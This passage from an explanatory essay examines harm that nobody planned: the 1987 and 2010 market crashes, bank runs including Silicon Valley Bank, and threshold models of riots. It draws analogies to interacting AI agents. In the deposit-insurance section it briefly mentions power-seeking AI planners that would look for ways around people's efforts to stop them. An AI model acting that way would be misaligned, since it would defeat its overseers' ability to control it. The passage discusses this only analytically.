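There were other feedback loops. Investors in futures had to put down a deposit, called margin, and add to it when their contracts lost value. On that Monday these demands were about ten times their average size, which probably left some traders unable to buy. Brokers also closed the positions of many small options investors who could not pay, which probably added to the selling. Shortly after one o'clock, news spread that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had mentioned a possible halt in trading. Traders reportedly sold more for fear of being stuck with what they held.

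On Tuesday, the Federal Reserve promised to supply money to the financial system and pressed banks to keep lending to brokers. Share prices in New York rose at the opening but soon fell again. They recovered when the Chicago exchanges suspended trading in index futures around midday, then fell again when futures trading resumed. This pattern fits the theory that futures trading was pushing share prices down, though it is only one episode on a confusing day. Prices began a lasting rise later that afternoon, as companies announced that they would buy back their own shares.

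### Mistaking a rule for bad news

Portfolio insurers sold a lot of shares on October 19, 1987, but their sales came to only 0.2 percent of the value of American shares. Hayne Leland, one of the inventors of portfolio insurance, and Mark Rubinstein pointed this out, and doubted that selling one share in 500 could make prices fall by 20 percent.

Leland later helped to explain how it could. *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (1990), which he wrote with Gerard Gennotte, models a market in which some investors know something about what shares are worth and others infer it from the price. When the price falls, the less informed investors cannot tell whether the sellers have bad news or are only following a rule. If they knew the sellers were following a rule, they would see a bargain and buy. If they suspect bad news, they lower their estimate of what the shares are worth, and the price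 has to fall further to attract buyers. The insurers then sell more, which looks like even worse news.

A much simpler formula gives the idea. Let h be the amount that insurers sell for each 1 percent fall in prices, in billions of dollars, and let k be the percentage by which each billion of sales lowers prices. Then:

total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − hk)

Suppose real news lowers prices by 1 percent, and h is 1. If other investors recognise that the insurers' selling isn't based on new information, k might be 0.1, and prices fall by about 1.1 percent in total. If they mistake it for informed selling, k might be 0.8, and the total fall is 5 percent. If k is 1 or more, prices keep falling until something else changes, such as the insurers running out of things to sell. In Gennotte and Leland's full model, supply can match demand at both a high price and a low one, and a small piece of news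 can move the market from one to the other.

Nobody in this model is irrational or wants a crash. The model also suggests a simple precaution: hedgers could announce their sales beforehand. Real investors in 1987 lacked the information that investors in the model need. According to Carlson, the SEC thought that other investors could not judge how much the insurers would sell based on their models, and that this may have made those investors less willing to buy.

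### Shiller's dissent

Shiller doubted that portfolio insurance had changed investors' behaviour very much. People had sold shares in falling markets to reduce risk long before anyone wrote a program to do it, so the funds that used portfolio insurance might have sold anyway. Shiller surveyed investors just after the crash. Of the institutions, 5.5 percent said they used portfolio insurance, but 10.2 percent had some policy of selling to limit losses, as did 10.1 percent of wealthy individuals.

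Shiller thought investors' state of mind might matter more. About a third of the individuals and half of the institutions said they had been thinking or talking about the crash of 1929 in the few days before 19 October. When prices fell sharply the week before, many may have decided that 1929 was happening again. None of the 605 individuals and only three of the 284 institutions mentioned the takeover bill, which the Brady Commission had named as a trigger.

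The share of institutions that used portfolio insurance is a poor measure of its effect, since three insurers made nearly a tenth of Monday's sales in New York. People who have just lived through a crash may also exaggerate how much they thought about crashes beforehand. Shiller makes a stronger point when he asks what the insured funds would have done without the programs, because we can't tell that from the volume of their sales.

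Regulators disagreed as well. The SEC thought trading strategies involving futures had made the decline faster and worse. The acting chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, was much more sceptical. He said the trading records of firms with large positions did not fit the theory of a downward spiral between insurers and arbitrageurs.

If Shiller is right, the crash was still a case of positive feedback, since people who sell because prices have fallen create the same loop as programs that do so. The dispute matters much more to whether computers are to blame than to whether great harm requires a planner.

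### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

By 2010, computers did much of the trading as well as the calculating. The flash crash began in the market for E-minis, electronically traded futures on the S&P 500 that were worth about $55,000 each. The staffs of the SEC and CFTC published a joint report on it that September. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives a detailed summary, and Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the report and add an analysis of trading records. The main events, in Eastern time, were these:

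| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| By 2:30 p.m. | The Dow is down about 2.5 percent amid worries about European government debt. Orders to buy E-minis have shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion. |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owns. |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | Fast traders and others buy the contracts. The fast traders accumulate about 3,300. |
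| 2:41 to 2:44 | The fast traders sell about 2,000 contracts while the program and others are also selling. E-minis fall by about 3 percent. Arbitrageurs buy them and sell shares, so shares fall too. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders exchange over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the volume, but buy only about 200 more than they sell. Prices fall another 1.7 percent, and orders to buy dwindle to $58 million. |
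| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers stop trading in E-minis for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. Prices steady and then start to rise. |
| 2:51 | The fund company's program stops selling. |
| 3:08 | E-minis are back near their price before the plunge. |

The fast traders were high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very often but hold few contracts at any time. Journalists identified the fund company as Waddell & Reed. Its program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company presumably took heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But when fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth, volume goes up even if no one wants to keep them.

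This created a loop that ran through volume. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves, and each contract that the program sells changes hands m times, counting the first sale. If the volume settles down, then:

program's sales per minute = 900 ÷ (1 − 0.09m)

If each contract it sells changes hands once, the program sells about 990 a minute. If each changes hands five times, it sells about 1,640. If each changes hands 12 times, trading volume keeps rising, and the program's sales grow by about 8 percent every minute. These numbers are invented, but the real program did sell faster as volume rose, while buyers were still struggling to absorb what it had already sold.

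Misunderstood Finance (2010), a blog, quotes the exchange, CME, defending the fund company. CME argued that the sales were a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume during the sales. That is a weak defence, because so much of the day's volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. It makes more sense to compare the 75,000 contracts with what other traders were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders as a group never held more than about 4,000.

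A separate crisis in individual shares lasted until about three o'clock. Many firms' trading systems had shut down automatically when prices moved too far, and people had to decide whether to turn them back on. Some firms later told regulators they had feared that a disaster had happened and they had not yet heard about it. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

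### What five seconds did

The exchange's system was meant to prevent a chain reaction of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. It paused trading if a run of these orders would have moved the price of an E-mini by more than 6 index points in either direction. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then set a single opening price by auction, as it did at the start of each day.

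The fund company's program kept selling after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold most of the remaining 40,000 while prices were rising, so its selling alone was not enough to keep prices falling. Buyers had come back, and the regulators concluded that the pause had given traders time to reassess and programs time to reset.

The timing is striking, but this is a single case. The pause came at the steepest part of the fall, when prices were already low enough to tempt buyers and might soon have started rising anyway. It also did not prevent the trouble in individual shares. Other trading halts provide evidence about whether pauses generally work.

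### Fast traders who kept to their habits

After the crash, many people accused the fast traders of deserting the market. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every trade in the main E-mini contract on 6 May and the three days before. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and measured, second by second, how changes in these traders' holdings related to changes in price. This relationship did not change significantly as prices fell, though it did for a group of slower intermediaries, who also bought and sold all day without building up large positions.

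This is strong evidence that the fast traders did not suddenly panic or attack the market. It doesn't prove that they behaved normally, since the fall lasted only about 800 seconds and the study could have missed a modest change. The study also covers only E-minis, not the individual shares in which some firms did withdraw.

The fast traders did harm even though they kept to their usual habits. They rarely held much for long, so they could not absorb a large sale, and when they sold their 2,000 contracts just before the pause, prices fell much further. They also tended to trade just ahead of price changes. In the three days before the crash, they normally made 34 percent of the purchases that accepted sellers' existing offers, but 58 percent just before the lowest asking price rose. One explanation is that they were quick enough to accept offers that slower traders had not yet updated.

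On an ordinary day these habits may have been useful, or at worst a nuisance to slower traders. On 6 May the fast traders behaved the same way during an unusually large and hurried sale. As with the snake on Guam, the conditions made their usual behaviour much more damaging.

### A manipulator in the market

Five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, or placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can accept them. Large sell orders can lower the price by making it look as if many people want to sell. The CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16* (2016) describes a settlement in which Sarao admitted manipulating the price of E-minis on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010.

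According to the CFTC's *Release Number 7486-16* (2016), Sarao's false orders that day were worth $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders. He cancelled them at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. The CFTC argued that they had contributed to an extreme imbalance between buyers and sellers. But the imbalance would have been large without them. According to the criminal complaint, in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, there were more than twice as many sell orders as buy orders by early afternoon. If 29 percent of the sell orders were false, genuine sell orders still outnumbered buy orders by at least 1.4 to 1.

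FindKnowDo's legal commentary *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* argues that Sarao's spoofing did not cause the crash because he spoofed habitually. His habit shows only that spoofing was not enough to cause a crash by itself. The fast traders also had habits, which had a greater effect when the market was doing badly.

In January 2020, a judge sentenced Sarao, who had already spent four months in jail, to a year of home detention. The charges had carried a combined maximum of 380 years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), he avoided prison because he had helped the government identify other cheats.

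Sarao planned to mislead other traders and profit from it, which makes it harder to say that nobody involved in the 2010 flash crash intended any harm. He was accused of manipulating prices and so contributing to the conditions for the crash, but not of setting out to cause one. The 1987 crash is therefore the clearer example of harm that nobody planned, while the 2010 crash may also show how a small dishonest scheme can add to a much larger disaster.

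### Predicted and actual falls

Albert Kyle, who had worked for the Brady Commission and was one of the authors of the flash crash study, later returned to the question of whether the selling was large enough to explain the crashes. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, start from the usual view among economists, which is that selling 1 percent of a market's shares should lower prices by no more than about 1 percent. Their own method starts from the idea that events in a busy market happen faster, so that a day of trading in index futures is like 225 days of trading in an ordinary share. Selling a twentieth of a day's volume is then a much bigger event in the busy market. Their formula is:

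predicted fall = 1 − e^(−x)

x = 0.0005 × (V ÷ $40 million)^(1/3) × (σ ÷ 2%)^(4/3) × q

V is the average daily volume in 2005 dollars, σ is the usual daily variation in prices, and q is the amount sold as a percentage of a day's volume. Kyle and Obizhaeva set the constants using about 400,000 orders in American shares from 2001 to 2005. In 1987, V was about $31.7 billion, σ was 1.35 percent, and portfolio insurers sold 67 percent of a day's volume over four days. That makes x about 0.18 and the predicted fall about 17 percent. Here are the results for five episodes:

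| Episode | Amount sold, % of a day's volume | Usual view, % fall | Kyle and Obizhaeva, % fall | Actual fall, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929: sales of shares bought with loans | 265 | 1.36 | 46.43 | 25 |
| 1987: portfolio insurance | 67 | 0.63 | 16.77 | 32 |
| 1987: a sale by George Soros three days after the crash | 2.3 | 0.01 | 6.27 | 22 |
| 2008: Société Générale closes a rogue trader's positions | 28 | 0.43 | 10.79 | 9.44 |
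| 2010: flash crash | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 5.12 |

The new method predicts the falls far better than the usual view does, but the actual fall was still nearly twice the prediction in 1987 and more than eight times the prediction in 2010. Kyle and Obizhaeva chose these episodes because they were crashes with good data, so the list may favour sales that had unusually large effects. The 1987 figure also does not explain what set off the insurers' selling. Much of that selling was a response to falling prices, so it was partly a result of the crash it is supposed to explain.

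Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the speed of selling accounts for much of the gap in 2010. The fund company's program finished in about 20 minutes, while two earlier orders of similar size had taken five and six hours. In a related model, the temporary part of a price fall is proportional to the speed of selling. In that model, selling 15 times as fast would turn a fall of 0.61 percent into one of about 9 percent, which is more than the actual fall. The adjustment is rough, and Kyle and Obizhaeva call this part of their discussion speculative.

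The effect in that model arises for much the same reason as in Gennotte and Leland's. Traders take very fast selling as a sign that very bad news is coming. When the news does not come, prices recover even while the selling continues, as they did on 6 May. Some firms feared an unknown cataclysm, which is direct evidence that some traders made this mistake.

### Programs that worked as designed

The programs in these crashes were coherent, at least in the narrow sense that each did what its makers had built it to do. The insurers' programs sold as prices fell, the arbitrageurs traded on price differences, and the fund company's program followed its target for volume. The results did not always serve the owners, since a fund that sells into a crash gets a bad price. But the crashes did not require any program to malfunction or change its aims, and no goal guided the market as a whole. They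 are therefore a better comparison for many consistent AI agents that react to one another than for a single agent whose goals keep changing.

Positive feedback is the answer to the second test. It operated through prices in 1987, and through both prices and volume in 2010. Thresholds added to it, because stop orders and policies for limiting losses take effect at particular prices. Selection played little part on either day, although investors had been copying one another in adopting portfolio insurance for several years before the 1987 crash. Unlike cancer and invasive species, the crashes required no new abilities or growing population, only programs and people that all responded to the same signals.

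Both crashes caused large financial losses but were far from catastrophic. In 2010 prices recovered most of their losses within the hour, but investors who had traded at bad prices were stuck with those trades unless the prices were bad enough for the exchanges to cancel them. Share prices stayed down longer after the 1987 crash, but markets were working more or less normally again within weeks. Kyle and Obizhaeva expect crashes of this kind to be short-lived, especially if governments respond well, and contrast them with banking crises, from which economies may take many years to recover.

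Most large sales do not end in a crash. Twice in the year before May 2010, a trader sold or bought about as many E-minis as the fund company sold that May, or more, and no flash crash followed. One of those trades was by the fund company itself, which used a mixture of people and programs and took more than five hours.

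## Bank runs: collapse from individually reasonable choices

Banking crises can harm an economy for much longer than a market crash, and many of them involve bank runs. Even a bank with good loans can fail in a run, because it keeps only part of its deposits in cash. It has lent most of the rest to people and companies who will repay over several years, and it can't sell those loans quickly at a good price. But depositors can withdraw their money at any time, and the bank pays them in the order they arrive. If they all come on the same day, those at the back of the queue may get nothing.

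### The Diamond–Dybvig model

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, explain why banks make promises they could not keep to everyone at once. In their model, people invest without knowing whether they will need their money early, and the investments pay well only if they are not cashed in early. People would like to insure themselves against an early need for money, but no insurer can check who really has one. A bank can offer something similar by paying people who withdraw early a little more than their share of the investments would fetch, which leaves less for those who wait.

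Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives an example in which 100 depositors each put 1 into a bank. The bank's assets are worth 100 if it sells them early and 200 if it holds them to the end. Everyone knows that 25 depositors will need their money early, but not which 25. Without a bank, those 25 would get 1 each and the others 2. The bank promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early, and the rest share whatever is left at the end. If only the 25 withdraw, the bank sells assets worth 32 to pay them. The remaining 68 grow to 136, so each of the other 75 depositors gets 1.81. The average payment falls from 1.75 to 1.68, but people who dislike risk may accept that in return for getting more if they need their money early.

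The other 75 are also free to withdraw early and keep the cash. Whether they should depends on how many people they expect to do the same. If n depositors withdraw early, then:

payment for waiting = 2 × (100 − 1.28n) ÷ (100 − n)

| Early withdrawals | Payment for waiting | Payment for withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.81 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 1.44 | 1.28 |
| 56.25% | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 60% | 1.16 | 1.28 |
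| 70% | 0.69 | 1.28 |
| 79% or more | 0 | 1.28 for the first 78 people, little or nothing for the rest |

A depositor should wait if they expect fewer than 56.25 percent of depositors to withdraw early, and withdraw if they expect more. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects only the 25 to withdraw, only they do, but if everyone expects a run, everyone joins it. In a run, the bank pays out 1 per depositor on average, but 22 of the 100 get little or nothing. Diamond and Dybvig point out that this is worse for everyone than having no bank, because people who held the assets themselves would have been sure of getting at least 1. All the depositors would prefer to avoid the run, but no single depositor can prevent it by waiting.

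Small changes in expectations don't move depositors from one outcome to the other. Someone who expects 27 percent to withdraw will still wait, and someone who expects 97 percent to withdraw will still run. According to Diamond, an unexpected run requires nearly all depositors to see something and believe that others see it too. A newspaper story about a bank in trouble could be enough even if many readers know it is false, because they may expect other readers to act on it. Diamond also suggests that a bank might want a large lobby or fast tellers, so that people passing by don't see a queue in the street and assume a run has started.

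### How likely a run is

The 1983 model shows that both outcomes are possible but not how likely each is. Goldstein and Pauzner's *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (2005) derives these probabilities by assuming that the return on the bank's assets is uncertain and that each depositor has a slightly different estimate of it.

A depositor who thinks the bank's prospects are terrible will withdraw regardless of what others do. Someone with a slightly better impression knows that others may have a worse one and withdraw, so this person withdraws too. The same reasoning applies to people with somewhat better impressions, but it weakens as the reward for waiting grows. Some banks, though, are so strong that nobody would withdraw early without needing the money, and a depositor who thinks a bank is nearly that strong can expect most others to wait. Goldstein and Pauzner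 prove that the two lines of reasoning meet at a single level of bank quality, below which depositors run and above which they stay.

Many of these runs are still panics. Some banks below the critical level would survive if people kept their money in, and their depositors run only because they expect others to. In the model, bad news can therefore cause a run on a bank that the news alone would not have ruined.

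Goldstein and Pauzner also find that runs become more likely as the bank promises more to people who withdraw early. In Diamond's example, a depositor whose impression is exactly at the critical level would consider any share of depositors withdrawing, from 25 to 100 percent, equally likely. Withdrawing would then pay about 1.24 on average and waiting only about 0.89, even if the assets were certain to double. By this reasoning, a promise of 1.28 is too generous, and the bank should give up some of the benefits of insurance to make runs less likely.

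### Panics or bad news

Economists have long disagreed about whether runs ruin sound banks or only finish off bad ones. In 1963, Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that many of the banks that failed in the Great Depression were sound until depositors ran. Friedman later called one of them, the Bank of United States, a "perfectly good bank". Other researchers have since found that it had made large real estate loans in a falling market, lent to insiders and used fraud to hide its weakness. Bank examiners knew about these problems well before it failed in December 1930.

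Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Failures*, review the dispute and offer a simple way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. Take an invented bank that owes its depositors $90 million and has $20 million in cash. If it paid out all its cash, it would still owe $70 million, which would have to come from its loans. Suppose also that closing the bank would destroy 10 percent of the loans' value. There are three possibilities:

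- If the loans are worth less than $70 million, the bank can't repay everyone, with or without a run.
- If they are worth between $70 million and about $77.8 million, the bank will survive if depositors wait but not if they run.
- If they are worth more than that, there is enough for everyone even if the bank closes, so nobody has to fear a run.

A panic can ruin this bank only in the middle range. That range is narrower if other banks will lend it cash, because it can then stay open.

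Before the United States had deposit insurance, failed banks eventually repaid about 75 percent of their remaining debts on average. A bank that was solvent before it closed could have repaid so little only if closing it destroyed at least a quarter of its loans' value. Correia and colleagues therefore think that most of the failed banks were already insolvent, including those that had suffered runs. This inference is reasonable, but some of the banks may have been sound despite the low average, and nobody knows exactly how much value the closures destroyed.

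*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) studied American banks from 1863 to 2024. It covered about 37,000 banks, according to the Richmond Fed, of which over 5,000 failed. Simple figures from the banks' published accounts predicted the failures well, and failures that involved runs were also strongly related to weak finances.

Studies of failed banks leave out the runs that banks survived. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) includes them by using language models to search old newspapers, and identifies 3,984 runs between 1863 and 1934. Most did not end in failure. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59 percent of runs ended in failure, but runs on the strongest tenth seldom did. Strong banks often survived by borrowing from other banks, getting new money from their owners, or stopping withdrawals while examiners checked their books.

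Newspapers attributed 53 of the runs in these data to rumours or confusion, and these are the closest the data come to pure panics. About six of them (11 percent) ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent. This is fairly strong evidence that a rumour can't easily destroy a healthy bank. But the sample is small, and newspapers may have been quicker to call a rumour false when the bank survived.

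Runs still matter under this view. Depositors did run on strong banks, especially after bad economic news or runs elsewhere in the same city. An insolvent bank may stay open for a long time if its depositors aren't paying attention, so a run can determine when it fails and how much damage the failure does. Correia and colleagues allow that runs may play a much larger part in the most severe crises.

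### Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank lost a large share of its deposits in a day. It mainly served technology and life-science companies and their investors. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of a review of the failure, the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited the money they had raised. It put much of this money into long-term government-backed bonds.

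The bonds were very likely to be repaid, but their market value fell when interest rates rose in 2022, because new bonds paid more. The bank had removed hedges that would have protected it. Accounting rules let it record most of the bonds at their original cost as long as it meant to hold them until they matured. So its main capital ratio was 12 percent, against an average of 10 percent for large banks, while its hidden losses grew. These losses would become much more urgent if depositors left and the bank had to sell the bonds.

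The depositors had good reason to be nervous, because about 94 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured, compared with an average of 41 percent for large banks. On 8 March, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Depositors took this as a sign of distress and withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, which would have brought the total to about 85 percent of its deposits. California's regulator closed the bank that morning.

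The Federal Reserve compares the run on Silicon Valley Bank with two from 2008. Wachovia lost about $10 billion in deposits in 8 days, and Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in 16 days. Silicon Valley Bank lost deposits more than 30 times as fast as either.

The review blames the bank's managers for failing to control its risks and the Federal Reserve's own supervisors for acting too slowly. It also concludes that better arrangements for emergency borrowing would probably not have saved the bank. This supports the view that runs follow bad news. But the losses explain why the bank was vulnerable better than they explain when it failed, because they had been building for months, and a week before the announcement 23 of 24 stock analysts still recommended buying or holding the shares.

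The case is a less clear example of harm without a planner because, according to the Federal Reserve, customers withdrew "in a coordinated manner" through a close network of investors and technology firms. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, depositors decide separately. Even so, customers who told one another to withdraw were trying to save their money, and the bank's collapse did not help them.

Social media may have made such coordination easier. In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) studied tweets about American banks. They had no hourly records of withdrawals, so they used falls in banks' share prices as a stand-in. In the latest version, banks often discussed on Twitter before the crisis lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during it. These banks also lost more deposits that quarter if they already had weaknesses that made runs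 likely.

The amount of attention on Twitter predicted losses, but negative messages did not increase the risk of a run. This fits Diamond's point that depositors care about what others have seen. In an earlier version of the study from June 2023, Cookson and colleagues estimated a loss of 6.6 points and linked negative messages to immediate falls in share prices. The study is better evidence that Twitter spread trouble among vulnerable banks than that it caused the run on Silicon Valley Bank.

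### Why deposit insurance works

Suppose the government guarantees 1.81 to every depositor in Diamond's example who waits, however many others withdraw. Waiting now pays more than withdrawing, even for someone who expects a run. Depositors still want as much money as possible, but the guarantee changes which choice gets them the most. If they all understand this, only the 25 who need money early will withdraw, and the government will not have to pay anything. Diamond and Dybvig think governments are better placed than private insurers to make this promise, because governments can raise taxes to keep it instead of holding large reserves.

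A bank could also stop the run by announcing that it would pay only the first 25 people who asked to withdraw early. The others would know that enough assets would remain to pay them 1.81, so they would have no reason to hurry. But if 30 people needed their money early, five of them could not withdraw it. Banks often suspended withdrawals before deposit insurance existed, and the public disliked it.

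Chicago Booth explains that insurance may lead a bank to take excessive risks, because the bank knows that a bad investment will not set off a run. Insurance also does not recover the money lost on bad loans, so someone still has to bear the loss if a bank is insolvent. Correia and colleagues therefore favour policies that keep banks solvent as well as policies that supply them with cash.

Still, deposit insurance can prevent a panic without changing anyone's goals or forcing anyone to stay. Depositors have no reason to get around a guarantee that gives them what they want, whereas the power-seeking planners Carlsmith describes would look for ways around whatever people did to stop them.

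### Coherent depositors and a run that serves nobody

Bank runs give the clearest answer yet to the first of the five tests. Each depositor consistently tries to protect their money, but the run as a whole has no goal. If the bank would otherwise have survived, the run leaves depositors as a group worse off by their own standards. If the bank was already insolvent, however, depositors are competing to avoid a loss that somebody has to bear, and those who withdraw early gain.

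A bank run therefore resembles a situation in which many consistent AI agents depend on a limited resource and act on what they expect one another to do. Researchers have tried something close to this by having language models play depositors.

Less consistent depositors would be safer in one respect, because failing to act on their interests can break the feedback that turns many sensible choices into a bank run. Correia and colleagues describe "sleepy" depositors who never withdraw early, whatever they hear. If 44 of the 100 people in Diamond's example were sleepy, at most 56 could withdraw early. That is just below the tipping point, so the others would do better to wait, and no run could start.

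Withdrawals create feedback because they leave less for those who wait, which gives them more reason to withdraw. Thresholds matter too. In Diamond's example, everyone who can wait has the same threshold of 56.25 percent, whereas people in a crowd may have very different ones. Selection plays little part in a run that lasts a few days.

About 9,000 American banks failed in the Great Depression. Between 1863 and 1934, runs on weak banks reduced a measure of local manufacturing by about 5 percent, while runs that began with rumours or confusion had no significant effect on the local economy. Banks that survived a run typically had fewer deposits and made fewer loans for over four years. This damage is serious and lasting, but far short of a catastrophe. Runs were uncommon even before deposit insurance. According to Correia and colleagues, a national bank had a 0.39 percent chance of a run in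 an average year and a 1.4 percent chance in a crisis year.

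## Riots, crowd crushes and mass violence without leaders

People in an angry crowd differ much more than the depositors in Diamond's example. One person might break a window alone, others would join in once ten people had, and many would never join. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that these differences can affect what a crowd does more than the average person's wishes do.

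### Granovetter's threshold model

In Granovetter's model, a person's threshold is how many others must join a riot before the benefits of joining outweigh the costs for that person. One cost is the risk of arrest, which falls as more people join. Granovetter calls someone with a threshold of 0, who will riot alone, an instigator.

In Granovetter's model, a person's threshold is the number of people who must already be rioting before that person joins. Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. Although the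 two crowds differ by only one person, Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

The same reasoning works for any mixture of thresholds. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that is rioting at step t, and let F(x) be the share of people with a threshold of x or less. Then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing at a resting point, where F(r) = r. At that point, the current number of rioters is enough to bring in the people who are already rioting, but nobody else. Here are two invented crowds of 100:

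| Threshold | People in crowd A | People in crowd B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 0 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 15 |
| 30 | 65 | 65 |

In crowd A, five people start and ten join them. The next group would join only if there were 20 rioters, so the riot stops at 15. In crowd B, five people have slightly lower thresholds and join once there are 15 rioters. That makes 20, which is enough for another 15 to join, and 35 is enough for everyone else, so all 100 people riot.

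Some of the sizes at which a riot can settle are more stable than others. The disturbance from one extra rioter dies out if each new rioter brings in fewer than one more on average, and grows if each brings in more than one, as in a market crash.

Granovetter also tried bell-shaped distributions with an average threshold of 25. As the standard deviation increased, the number of rioters in a crowd of 100 rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passed about 12.2. The average threshold was still 25, but enough people now had low thresholds for their rioting to draw in those near the average.

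### Consistent people and unpredictable crowds

Suppose crowds of 100 gather at random from a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent. Granovetter calculated that a crowd has a 37 percent chance of containing no instigator, and a 14 percent chance of containing one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of all crowds produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city may produce dozens.

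A record of riot sizes alone would show great variation, even though nobody's threshold ever changed. This is another reason to be cautious about measures of variation between runs. If a group of AI agents behaves very differently on two occasions, each agent may still be following the same rules.

Chance matters less in large crowds. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Fontanari, 2026) models crowds with a single instigator in which the share of people with a threshold of x or less is x^α. If α is 0.5, one person in ten will join once 1 percent of the crowd is rioting. If α is 2, only one in 10,000 will. In an extremely large crowd, everyone riots if α is below 1, and almost nobody does if it is above 1. In smaller crowds, either can happen over a range of α values around 1. The width of that range is inversely proportional to the square root of the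 crowd's size, so it is a tenth as wide for a crowd 100 times as large.

Large riots can also be more fragile than small ones. In one set of simulations, Granovetter's colleagues gave friends more influence than strangers. In the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, this usually broke the chain of people joining and reduced the riot from 100 people to one. In the slightly altered crowd, where only the instigator had rioted, the riot rarely grew beyond five or ten people.

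Inconsistent people can restart a chain that would have stopped if everyone were consistent. If each of the other 99 people in that altered crowd has a 1 percent chance of joining on a whim, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will, and two rioters are enough to set off everyone else. Inconsistency can also stop a chain, since sleepy depositors who fail to act on their interests can stop a bank run. Its effect depends on whether it makes people act too little or too much.

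### Tests against real riots

Nobody can measure people's thresholds before a riot, so direct tests are rare. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) notes that researchers had mainly used the model for illustration and theory. Researchers can more easily test whether riots spread as they would if people were responding to other rioters.

The French riots of 2005 began in a poor suburb of Paris and lasted about three weeks. *Epidemiological modelling of the 2005 French riots* (Bonnasse-Gahot, Berestycki and colleagues, 2018) compared daily police records from across the country with a model like those used for epidemics. The model had only a few adjustable numbers and one measure of local deprivation, but it closely matched where and when the riots happened. Rioting spread from town to town, although the rioters did not travel. Nearby towns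 influenced one another most, even though news of the riots was available everywhere.

Toby Davies and colleagues (2013) built a similar model of the London riots of August 2011. It combined contagion with the distance people would travel and the deterrent effect of the police, and it reproduced the general pattern of the disorder. John Drury, Clifford Stott and colleagues (2020) instead interviewed people who had been involved, and found that many shared a hostility to the police and that signs of police weakness encouraged them to act.

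These studies are good evidence that riots spread, but weaker evidence for Granovetter's mechanism, because models with different rules for individuals can produce similar waves. The interviews fit the idea that people join when the risk of arrest falls, but they also suggest that it matters who is rioting and why, as well as how many.

Granovetter suggested that chance could also explain a pattern in American riots of the 1960s. Seymour Spilerman had found that the absolute size of a city's Black population best predicted how many racial disorders it had. He thought that larger communities were better able to mobilise and had more incidents that could set off a riot. Granovetter pointed out that the number of incidents would matter even if every crowd had the same mix of thresholds. If each incident has a 10 percent chance of becoming a large riot, a city with ten incidents has a 65 percent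 chance of at least one large riot.

In Granovetter's model, each rioter is coherent, but the riot has no goal. Each person joins once enough others have, so every new rioter can prompt more people to join. The harm can be serious, but it is usually local. The 1965 Watts riot in Los Angeles, which Granovetter describes as more than 1,850 separate acts over five days, killed 34 people, and the English riots of 2011 killed five.

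### How a crowd crush happens

People in a riot choose to riot, but people in a crowd crush kill others "even though typically nobody wants to harm anybody" (*Saving Human Lives*, 2014). The paper objects to words such as "stampede" and "mass panic" because they hide the physical causes and imply that the people in the crowd are at fault.

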